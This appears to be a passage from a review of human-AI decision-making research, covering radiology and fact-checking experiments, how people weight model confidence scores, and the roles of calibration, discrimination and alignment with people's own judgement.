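| Effect of double-counting | Share of cases | Observed | Ideal use | Underweighting only | Underweighting and double-counting |
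| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

Only the last column, which includes double-counting, has the same signs as the observed changes. It predicts about half of the harm in the bottom row and almost none in the middle row, which contains most of the cases. In the top row, underweighting alone comes closer to the observed change. Signal dependence neglect therefore explains the direction of the harm better than its size, though noise in the radiologists' reports may account for some of the gap between the predicted and observed changes.

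The estimated weights also changed when Agarwal and colleagues first corrected the radiologists' own probabilities to match how often the finding was present, with b rising to 0.60 and d falling to 0.64. The first version still fitted best, so the evidence for signal dependence neglect still held. But the two weights were now nearly equal, so there was little sign that radiologists underweight the score relative to their own judgement. The corrected weights arguably suit the worked example better, because the radiologist's 25% there is accurate. Using them, she would arrive at 59% rather than 38%.

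This analysis depends on an assumption about what the radiologists saw, which can't be observed directly. Agarwal and colleagues instead use the probabilities each radiologist reported, without the score, for all of the patient's findings. They assume that once the truth and these reports are known, the score is unrelated to what the radiologist saw. This could fail if she noticed a faint shadow that also raised the model's score but did not affect the probabilities she reported. The analysis would then count information she already had as coming from the score, and overstate how much an ideal user could gain from it.

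Agarwal and colleagues didn't pre-register these model tests, unlike the experiment's main comparisons, so they could have chosen the method after seeing the data. Reassuringly, the first version also performed best when they pooled all the findings with model scores, used the radiologists' overall judgement of whether the patient was normal, or used a different statistical method. But outperforming two alternatives doesn't show that radiologists ignore the overlap completely, because they might allow for some of it.

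There is some evidence that people partly allow for the overlap between their own information and a model's. Kong and colleagues analysed data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a language model's response. The workers gave the model about 0.29 of the weight they should have, but the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored the overlap completely. However, the overlap was only about 7% for one model and 13% for the other, so the workers had little opportunity to double-count. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after they saw the response.

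### Other explanations

Radiologists might report whichever number is higher, their own or the model's, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis. In the worked example this would give 40%, close to the 38% from the estimated weights, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart at middling scores. They are easier to tell apart at low scores, because someone who always takes the higher number never lowers her estimate. Radiologists did lower theirs, on average, when the score was close to zero, and became more accurate as a result. Agarwal and colleagues also found that this rule fitted the data worse than their preferred version of the equation. A milder tendency to revise upwards more readily than downwards would be harder to rule out.

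Grether's equation may be the wrong description. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation of "over" or "under". People who were nearly certain changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted them, whereas the equation predicts that they would hardly change them. Overall, the equation captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's responses, while simpler rules, such as moving part of the way towards a fixed belief, captured more than 90%. Kovach and colleagues also reanalysed the radiologists' data and found tentative signs of the same pattern, but only for scores above 0.66 or below 0.33.

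A radiologist who moved a fixed share of the way towards the displayed number would also do worse at middling scores. If she correctly started at 5% and moved a quarter of the way towards 40%, she would end at 14%. The two accounts predict different results if she starts at 60%. Moving a quarter of the way towards 40% would lower her estimate to 55%, whereas the estimated weights would raise it to about 70%, because 40% is still far above the base rate. In an earlier version of the radiology study, Grether's equation, with the score treated as independent, fitted better than 11 other models, as Kovach and colleagues note. Under either account, the radiologist makes the mistake of not considering how much of the information in the score she already has.

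Kovach and colleagues also show why the "correct beliefs" part of the benchmark matters. If researchers allow people to hold any belief about how the advice relates to what they have already seen, Bayes' rule can explain almost any change in their estimates. The only exception is a change from an initial estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the relationship from the data. Their results are therefore evidence against Bayes' rule with correct beliefs, but a radiologist who applied the rule perfectly to a mistaken idea of how the model works could respond the same way.

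Finally, a score can change how carefully people look. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) allow for this in the theory behind *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose a doctor will take a careful look instead of a quick one only if it raises her accuracy by at least 6 percentage points. Without a score, a quick look makes her 80% accurate and a careful one 92%, so she looks carefully. With the score, a quick look gives 90% and a careful one 95%, so she looks quickly, and her accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. Her reasoning is sound, and the effort she saves is worth more to her than the 2 points she loses, but her patients are worse off.

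In theory, people should reduce their effort mainly when the score indicates high confidence, because examining a case carefully is more useful when the score is near the threshold. Reduced effort is therefore a poor explanation for the harm in the radiology experiment, which occurred at middling scores and among radiologists who took slightly longer when they could see the scores.

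## Do experiments on other tasks find the same harm?

If radiologists did worse because they counted the same evidence twice, the harm should be smaller on tasks where people have evidence of their own and a middling score is close to the base rate. Fact-checking meets both conditions. Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, two of the economists behind the radiology experiment, later ran a much larger fact-checking experiment with Alexander Wolitzky. They found that seeing a middling score made almost no difference to people's accuracy.

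### The fact-checking experiment

Participants judged whether statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia, were true. The researchers kept 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. Each statement appeared with a model score and a link to a Google search. Participants used a slider to give the probability that the statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as answering "true". They then saw the correct answer.

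The scores came from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words. To calibrate these raw scores, they sorted them into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

Participants knew the base rate and earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates. Both kinds of error cost them the same amount, so the decision threshold was 0.5, which is also the score at which the model's prediction is least certain.

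In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements, always with the score on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues used these 45,030 judgements to estimate V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x.

On statements with a score of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the model alone would have been right half the time. But when the score was below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than the model alone would have been. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so people were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the model alone.

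People also put less effort into statements with high confidence scores, spending about 40% less time on those scored 100% than on those scored 50%.

The 12-point advantage at a score of 50% shows that people had or found information that the model lacked. They reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. But the advantage doesn't show that the score helped them, because everyone in the first stage could see it. Without the score, the same people might have been right 58% or 66% of the time, and V(0.5) would be 0.62 either way.

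### With and without the score

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the model classified the clear cases itself and people judged only the rest.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
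| People decide everything and see one of three values | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Model decides clear cases; people see the score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides clear cases; people don't see the score on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The predictions come from the first stage, and the one in the top row is the accuracy measured there. The others assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is given, not on how precise or detailed the information behind it is. Under this assumption, someone who knows only that 65% of statements are true should do as well as someone who sees a score of 65%. People without the score did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the model was sure about were also a little easier for people.

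Seeing the score raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when they made every decision. Their average error fell from 0.370 to 0.338 on the main measure from the radiology experiment, in which the radiologists' average error didn't fall.

The gain came from the cases where the model was fairly sure. In the three-value arrangement, participants saw the average score of one of three bands (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of the exact score. Agarwal and colleagues also report how often people who saw no score were right in the same bands:

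| Model score | Accuracy without the score | Accuracy with the three-value score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.40 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.40 to 0.68 | 64% | about 64% |
| Above 0.68 | 74% | 78% |

The middle figure in the last column is the prediction from the first stage. The measured accuracy was consistent with it, and the overall accuracy of 72.5% implies nearly the same number. This result is the closest equivalent to the radiology result on mid-range scores, and it shows no harm.

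Participants in this comparison saw 57% for the whole middle band, and an exact score might have affected them differently. The two arrangements in which the model decided the clear cases provide some evidence on this. In one, people saw the exact score for each uncertain statement, while in the other they knew only that 57% of the statements they received were true. Overall accuracy was 0.2 points higher when people saw the score, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). People judged a little under half of the statements, so the difference was roughly half a point on the uncertain ones. The estimate is precise enough to make an average loss of much more than one point unlikely, although the two arrangements sent slightly different ranges of scores to people.

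Wrong labels are also unlikely to hide a large effect. When the researchers checked 50 statements, they disagreed with the database on three and couldn't settle three more. If 6% of labels are wrong at random, a true ten-point loss in accuracy would still show up as nearly nine points.

These are averages over a band, however. A small loss at some scores within it could have offset a small gain at others.

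### Why a middling score changed so little

Participants learned little from the value of 57% because they already knew that 65% of statements were true. It gave them only a slight reason to doubt a statement, and "true" was still the better guess for anyone with no other evidence.

The exact scores added little to this because V(x) is fairly flat in the middle. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the uncertain statements score 0.45 and half score 0.65, and that people are right 62% of the time when they see 0.45 and 66% when they see 0.65, for an average of 64%. If V(x) is a straight line between the two points, people who see only the average score of 0.55 will also be right 64% of the time. The exact score improves average accuracy only if V(x) curves upwards.

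Participants who could see the score didn't become noticeably less careful with statements scored between 0.25 and 0.75 either. They spent about one second less on each, which is within the margin of error, compared with seven seconds less on statements scored above 0.75. People's own evidence became less precise mainly on statements the model rated as probably false, where that evidence alone would have given the right answer 2.7 points less often.

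People did misuse the scores, but mostly when the model's confidence was high. They gave its score too little influence over their answers, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this was more because they overrated themselves than because they underrated the model. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

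To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the answers of participants who saw no score to estimate how informative people's own evidence was. They then compared how much people changed their answers in response to each kind of evidence with how much they should have. People responded far too strongly to their own evidence and only slightly too weakly to the model's. In a simple version of Grether's equation, their weights were 1.6 on their own evidence and 0.8 on the score, compared with about 0.88 and 0.26 for the radiologists.

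Suppose half of a set of statements are true. After her own search, a participant thinks one of them is 27% likely to be true, and the model's independent score is 80%. Combining the two correctly gives 60%, so she should answer "true". If she instead gives her own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the score a weight of 0.8, when both should be 1, she ends at 38% and answers "false". Correcting only the weight on the score would raise her estimate to 45%, and she would still answer "false", while correcting only the weight on her own evidence would raise it to 53%, and she would answer "true".

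The researchers estimate that removing people's overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the model would raise it by 0.1 points. They didn't pre-register this analysis, which assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way and that seeing the score changes people's own evidence only by changing how hard they work.

Overconfidence does little harm when the score is uninformative. If a participant's own evidence points to 60%, giving it a weight of 1.6 raises her estimate to 66%, but she answers "true" either way. This fits another result from the researchers, who built a statistical rule that combined each participant's reported probability with the model's score. The rule was about two points more accurate than the participants overall, but no more accurate at middling scores, so there was little misuse of the score to correct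 in that range.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Most other experiments compare a score with a bare recommendation, and not with having no model at all.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 income experiment, people who saw no confidence score chose the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Showing the score led people to choose the model's answer more often when its confidence was high than when it was low, but it did not make them more accurate.

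Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was sure, people usually agreed with it already, so the score could correct few mistakes. When it was unsure, people were no more accurate than it was, so they gained nothing by keeping their own answers. Some participants also knew the marital status of the person in each case when the model didn't, but this made no significant difference. Knowing it may not have helped people much, since leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy by only about one point.

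Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find a benefit from showing the model's probability. They had 445 people predict incomes, credit risks or whether students would pass a course. One group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a display of its probability. The prediction improved accuracy substantially, and the probability improved it a little more (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, four ways of displaying the uncertainty worked about equally well.

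Marusich and colleagues don't break accuracy down by the model's confidence, so the benefit could have come entirely from cases where the model was sure. They also used the true answers to check their uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which isn't possible for a real decision. For a single case, that check mostly tests whether the model's prediction was right, not whether its probabilities were calibrated. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty display were more accurate than the model, so the rest would have done at least as well by following it every time.

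The benefit didn't reappear in a newer study with harder tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They chose the questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. On the puzzles, people who saw the model's probabilities for each possible answer were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for people working alone, but they didn't do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. On the LSAT questions, accuracy was 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with the answer alone. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

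Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the model's answer had stood whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next. People would have ended up with 95.0% of the model's correct answers, up from 75.8%, while correcting 31.2% of its mistakes, down from 37.5%. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment and applied it to the same answers, so the gain may be exaggerated. But it is consistent with the fact-checking results, where people lost accuracy mainly by overruling the model when its confidence was high.

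People resisted confident predictions even more clearly in a study of lie detection. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether accounts of events such as surgery and car accidents were true. Each account came with a prediction from a made-up model at one of five confidence levels. People departed further from more confident predictions, especially predictions that the writer had lied. Their input either made the model's results worse or had no effect.

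However, the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident prediction was no more likely to be right than an undecided one, and participants who ignored the levels were right to do so. The result therefore doesn't show that people use real confidence scores badly. The answer scale may also explain some of the pattern, since someone who always answers near the middle will be furthest from the most confident predictions.

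### When the person and the model are both unsure

The radiology experiment sorted cases by the model's confidence and by the radiologist's, but not by both at once. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, sorted cases by both at once on a version of the income task. They chose cases where the model's confidence was either at most 65% or at least 80%, and where they expected people to be either sure or unsure. A trial with 15 people confirmed that people's confidence differed between the cases expected to make them sure and those expected to make them unsure.

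The main experiment had 112 participants in four groups. Each person judged four cases of every combination, first alone and then with help from the model. One group saw only the model's prediction, and another also saw its confidence score. The table shows how much accuracy in these two groups changed between their first and final answers, in percentage points.

| Person | Model | Prediction only | Prediction and confidence score |
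| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure | Unsure | +5.4 | +8.9 |
| Unsure | Sure | +22.3 | +10.7 |
| Sure | Unsure | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| Sure | Sure | +4.5 | −2.7 |

There is no sign of harm in cases where both were unsure. Accuracy on these cases rose somewhat more with the confidence score than without it. The other two groups, who saw additional information about the model, also improved, by 8.9 and 6.3 points.

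However, the groups were small, with about 28 people in each. Each figure in the table therefore represents about 112 answers, and the difference between +5.4 and +8.9 is only four answers. Only the two changes in the table's second row were statistically significant. In that row, the group that saw the confidence score improved less, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the score did harm, because that group was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

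Papantonis and Belle assigned the cases to categories in advance instead of sorting them by each person's first answer. Random variation in those answers therefore can't create a false impression that unsure people benefit, as it can in the radiology experiment's comparison of sure and unsure radiologists. But people might have corrected some answers on a second look even without the model, and Papantonis and Belle's experiment had no group that took a second look without it.

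The bottom row resembles the radiology result for confident readers. People who were sure of their answers did slightly worse after seeing that the model's confidence was also high, and the drop was 5.4 points in the group that also saw explanations of the predictions. Some of the drop could happen without any bias, because people who are usually right have more correct answers to change by mistake than wrong answers to fix.

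### Why was radiology different?

The fact-checkers shared much less evidence with their model than the radiologists did, so they had less to count twice. The radiologists and CheXpert looked at the same image, whereas GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training and the fact-checkers could search the web. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the answers of people who couldn't see them was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Both correlations would have been zero if people and GPT-4o had relied on completely separate evidence.

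Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to tasks where people's information overlaps more with the model's. They cite a 2025 experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people had no information that the model lacked. Participants made better decisions when they saw a signal with only two possible values than when they saw the exact score.

The base rate may matter as much. In the fact-checking experiment, 65% of the statements were true, and scores in the middle band fell on both sides of that rate. Taken at face value, those scores multiply the odds that a statement is true by 0.35 to 1.1. In the radiology experiment, where positive cases were much rarer, the harmful scores multiply the odds of disease by 1.5 to 8.7. Counting evidence that strong twice can easily change a decision, but a fact-checker who counted a score of 57% twice would hardly change her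 answer.

The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Repeating the fact-checking experiment with only 15% of the statements true would help separate the effects of the two differences.

Differences in how much people relied on the model don't explain the results. The fact-checkers gave its score about three times as much weight as the radiologists did, but middling scores did not measurably harm their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. That might explain the different weights, but not why the professionals did worse.

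Experience may protect people from misleading estimates. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training to be specialists, on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Their recommendations were right 84.0% of the time when the model's risk estimate fitted the case and 67.3% of the time when it didn't. Advanced residents only dropped from 90.7% to 89.3%, so nearly all of the decline was among the less experienced. However, these estimates were misleading rather than uncertain, and every resident saw an estimate of some kind. Experienced doctors may find it easier to dismiss a clearly wrong estimate than to decide how much weight to give a plausible one.

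Feedback could have helped the fact-checkers, who saw the right answer after every statement. The radiologists had studied 50 example X-rays before they began. However, the fact-checkers' accuracy changed little during the experiment, although they became faster. Papantonis and Belle's participants got feedback only during practice, and they showed no clear harm on uncertain cases either.

Part of the difference comes from how the experiments measure accuracy. A fact-checker who raises her estimate that a false statement is true from 20% to 40% is still counted as right, because both numbers are below 50%. A radiologist who makes the same change for a healthy patient adds 20 percentage points to her error. If she had the median radiologist's threshold of 33%, she would also order an unnecessary follow-up. The radiologists' follow-up decisions also got worse at middling scores, so the measure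 can't explain the whole difference.

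## Does the harm depend on how well the score matches the model's real accuracy?

The fact-checkers saw calibrated scores, while CheXpert's scores seem to have been too high, which could be another reason why middling scores made the radiologists less accurate but not the fact-checkers. It can't be the only reason, because even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead someone who counts the same evidence twice. Experiments that vary the quality of the score suggest that calibration matters less than whether the score is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but most report only averages.

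### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person can use each model's answers and scores. Without a model's help, the person is right 65% of the time, regardless of how confident the model is.

| Model | Confidence score shown | How often it is right | Person's best accuracy if she believes the scores |
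| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% on every answer | 70% | 70% |
| B | 90% on half, 50% on the rest | 90% and 50% | 77.5% |
| C | 60% on half, 55% on the rest | 90% and 50% | 65% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones, so the user does best by always following it. Model B is also calibrated, and she can reach 77.5% accuracy by following it when it shows 90% and trusting herself when it shows 50%. Model C separates its answers as well as B does, but it shows only 60% on the half that are 90% accurate. If she believes those scores, she will always trust herself. She can reach 77.5% with C too if she learns from experience that a score of 60% means 90%.

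Developers can correct C's scores without changing the model, by displaying 90% instead of 60%, but relabelling can't make A's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) make the same distinction in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance is 0.5 for A and about 0.74 for B and C. This measure is also called an AUC, but the AUC in the radiology experiment compared positive cases with negative ones.

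Li and Steyvers tested the effect of discrimination in an experiment with 110 people, who watched three-second animations and judged which of four colors had the most dots. They answered, saw a simulated assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answers. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 rounds.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
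| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People reached 78% accuracy with the least accurate assistant, higher than with three of the four more accurate ones. Each row has only 21 to 23 people, but the trend is clear. People also came fairly close to the best they could have done. If their mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's, they would have reached about 84% in the fourth row and 81% in the last by following it when it was confident and trusting themselves otherwise.

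These are averages over all rounds, so they don't show how people did when the assistant was unsure. Also, a calibrated score that separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly is rarely in the middle, so it leaves few borderline cases to study.

### When high confidence is undeserved

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could revise their answers. The suggestions were right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

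The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated suggestions, but by only 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones.

The table shows two measures of bad reliance, and higher numbers are worse on both. The first compares how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion with how often they kept the right answer. The second compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite a right suggestion with how often they switched to the suggestion.

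| Type of suggestion | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The figure of 0.46 appears twice because, by the study's definition, a wrong suggestion is miscalibrated exactly when its confidence is high. The main finding is therefore that people followed high-confidence suggestions more than low-confidence ones, whether or not the confidence was justified.

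Fregosi and colleagues use "miscalibrated" in an unusual sense. A calibrated model that shows 80% will be wrong one time in five, and they would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. Their comparison is closer to one between a score that is always high when the model is right and low when it is wrong, and a score that does the reverse. Few real models are that bad, so correcting an ordinary model's calibration would probably gain much less than 18 points. The two groups of suggestions also came with different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles themselves could explain some of the gap.

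The five puzzles with medium confidence come closest to testing an unsure model. Accuracy improved on them, and people rarely gave up right answers for wrong suggestions. However, the improvement is relative to people's first attempts at hard puzzles, and nobody saw a suggestion without a confidence label, so the study can't show whether the label itself helped or hurt.

### Can an exaggerated score help?

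*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found a benefit from exaggerating confidence, which is surprising if overconfident suggestions mislead people. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or whether someone had a high income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its stated confidence was roughly calibrated before it was exaggerated.

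People changed their responses only about half the time after seeing this advice. The researchers built a statistical model of how people responded, then used it to work out how to distort the advice's confidence so that final answers should be most accurate. The resulting formula raised the confidence of all the advice without changing which answer it favored.

They then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two tasks with British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher overall with exaggeration (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

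An inflated score can help more than a calibrated one if people discount what they are told. Suppose someone with no opinion of her own gives a score half the weight it deserves, measured in log-odds. If the model's real accuracy is 70%, a calibrated score of 70% will move her only to about 60%, but a score of 84% will move her to about 70%. According to the review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people tend to discount advice, whether from AI or from other people, because they can't see the reasoning behind it. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people may also not fully grasp what a number like 0.7 means.

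The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Exaggerating the confidence scores didn't change their order, so the most reliable answers still showed the highest confidence and discrimination stayed the same. Fregosi and colleagues' miscalibrated suggestions reversed that order. The advice in the exaggeration study was also generally more accurate than the people receiving it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have raised their average accuracy. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was right about 90% of the time than on the two where it was right 78% of the time.

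Vodrahalli and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for cases where the advice had low confidence, which is where exaggerating confidence is riskiest. One setting they use as an illustration multiplies the odds of the favored answer by about 2.7. Advice that is right 55% of the time would be shown with 77% confidence. Someone who would be right 65% of the time on those cases on her own should ignore the advice, but she might follow it if she sees 77%.

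The problem is worse when the decision threshold isn't 50%. The same setting would exaggerate the model's confidence in "no opacity", turning an opacity score of 0.40 into 0.20. That would take the patient from above the median radiologist's threshold of 0.33 to well below it. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method isn't suitable for practical use.

### Do people notice better calibration?

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating a model changes what people do with its predictions. They asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and 175 people how likely they were to approve a loan. Different groups saw the original probabilities, calibrated ones, or versions adjusted for how people perceive probabilities.

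Calibration cut the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities from about 9 percentage points to 1 for rain, and from 6 to 1 for loans. But it made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions tracked the predictions. That isn't very surprising, since each person saw only 20 cases and could hardly have noticed errors of this size.

The adjusted probabilities had a larger effect. The adjustment was based on prospect theory, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the researchers' settings, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore displayed more extreme numbers, each chosen to feel like the calibrated probability. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the adjusted predictions significantly more closely than the calibrated but unadjusted ones.

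This adjustment hardly changes middling scores, since a 50% probability has to be shown as about 56% for people to perceive it as 50%. It so avoids the largest distortions in Vodrahalli and colleagues' method, but offers little help near a threshold of 50%. Nizri and colleagues measured only the average correlation between predictions and decisions, not accuracy, and following the predictions more closely is an improvement only when the person has nothing useful to add.

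### When a calibrated score clashes with the person's own judgement

A score can be calibrated and discriminate well overall, yet still be hard to combine with what a person already thinks. In an invented example, harmless old scars on an X-ray make both a radiologist and a model suspicious. The table below shows what share of patients has the disease in each of four equal-sized groups.

| Radiologist's own view | Model score of 0.4 | Model score of 0.6 |
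| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 10% | 80% |
| Suspicious | 70% | 40% |

The score is calibrated, because the columns average 40% and 60%. The radiologist's judgement is also informative, since the disease is present in 55% of the patients she suspects and 45% of the others. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should follow up only when she and the model disagree. She would then be right 75% of the time.

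She is unlikely to discover this rule, because it requires her to treat a higher score as reassuring whenever she is already suspicious. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person wouldn't do so. If she follows up one patient, she would also follow up any patient for whom her own suspicion and the model's score were both higher. Under that restriction, the best she can do here is 70%. They proved that in infinitely many situations like this, the score is perfectly calibrated but nobody who follows the restriction can make the best decisions.

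The difficulty disappears if the score is aligned with the person's confidence, meaning that the chance of disease never falls when both rise. One way to do this is to calibrate the score separately for each level of her confidence. In the example, the display would show 10% or 80% when she was doubtful and 70% or 40% when she was suspicious. She would have to record her view before seeing the score, and the developers would need enough past cases at each level.

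This argument is about lost benefit more than harm. Even with the unaligned score, the radiologist in the example can be right 70% of the time, compared with 55% on her own. "Rational" also has a narrower meaning here than in the Bayesian sense, since someone who knew all four percentages would have no trouble using the score.

Alignment may also make a score easier to learn from. With four levels of personal confidence and 100 possible scores, someone might have to learn the right decision for 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each confidence level. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that the difficulty of learning need not grow with the number of possible scores if alignment is perfect, but can grow if it isn't. Their proof assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer afterwards, but many doctors and loan officers don't.

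### A card game that tests alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in existing data from the four tasks Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People given advice outperformed the advice alone only at recognising cities, the best-aligned task. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the researchers advised caution and ran their own experiment.

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, made a guess and estimated the probability that the drawn card was red. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. About 400 people, split into four groups, played 24 rounds each, and another 302 supplied data for adjusting the AI's scores.

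The AI's score was calibrated by design. Each score was used for two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same number. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile was redder than the score implied, and too many when it was less red. Their own impressions therefore suggested adjusting the score in the wrong direction in the cases where they could have corrected it.

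When people's first guess wasn't the best one, the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. When it was already the best, the better-aligned groups stuck with it 1 or 2 points less often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the lowest calibration error in the worst-aligned group, so poor calibration can't explain the difference.

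But choosing the cards also changed how often people and the AI made the same mistakes. In the worst-aligned group, the cards pulled people's impressions towards the AI's score, so the score less often gave them a reason to reconsider a bad guess. Some of the 15 points could come from these shared mistakes.

The fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its members saw cards chosen the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers adjusted the score to match each person's stated confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 20 points to 12. People ended with the best guess about 2 points more often, whether or not they had started with it, though the evidence was weak for those who had started with a worse guess. The benefit looks small so far, though a better adjustment might do more.

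The experiment supports the idea that alignment matters on average. It doesn't show whether alignment prevents harm in borderline cases, because the researchers sorted the results by whether the first guess was the best one, not by how close the score was to 50%.

### When a language model describes its own confidence

Language models can express confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure", as well as in numbers. Readers have to guess how much confidence the words convey. Even researchers disagree about this. Fregosi and colleagues note that one study treated 75% as high confidence while another treated it as medium.

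Words can still help if they reflect real differences in accuracy. Li and Steyvers describe a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which language models whose confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones conveyed that confidence through their explanations, which helped people identify the answers that were likely to be right. However, people could improve at this overall without getting better at judging answers the model was unsure about.

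Language models also differ in discrimination, or how well their confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Li and Steyvers found wide variation among 102 versions of open models on multiple-choice tests. More accurate models usually discriminated better, with a correlation of 0.84 on a reading-comprehension test, but some versions of Llama had low accuracy and good discrimination. These are older models, and the researchers took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to each option. A model's written statements about its confidence may be more or less informative than those probabilities.

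The fact-checking experiment also used a model's probabilities, so its reassuring result for middling scores may not apply to a chatbot that describes its confidence in words. Fregosi and colleagues tested a simulated AI that did this, and people rated its highly confident suggestions as more useful than its hesitant ones (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Ratings differed much less by whether the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its suggestion (2.21 when it did, 2.09 when it didn't).

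## Is the harm a form of automation bias?

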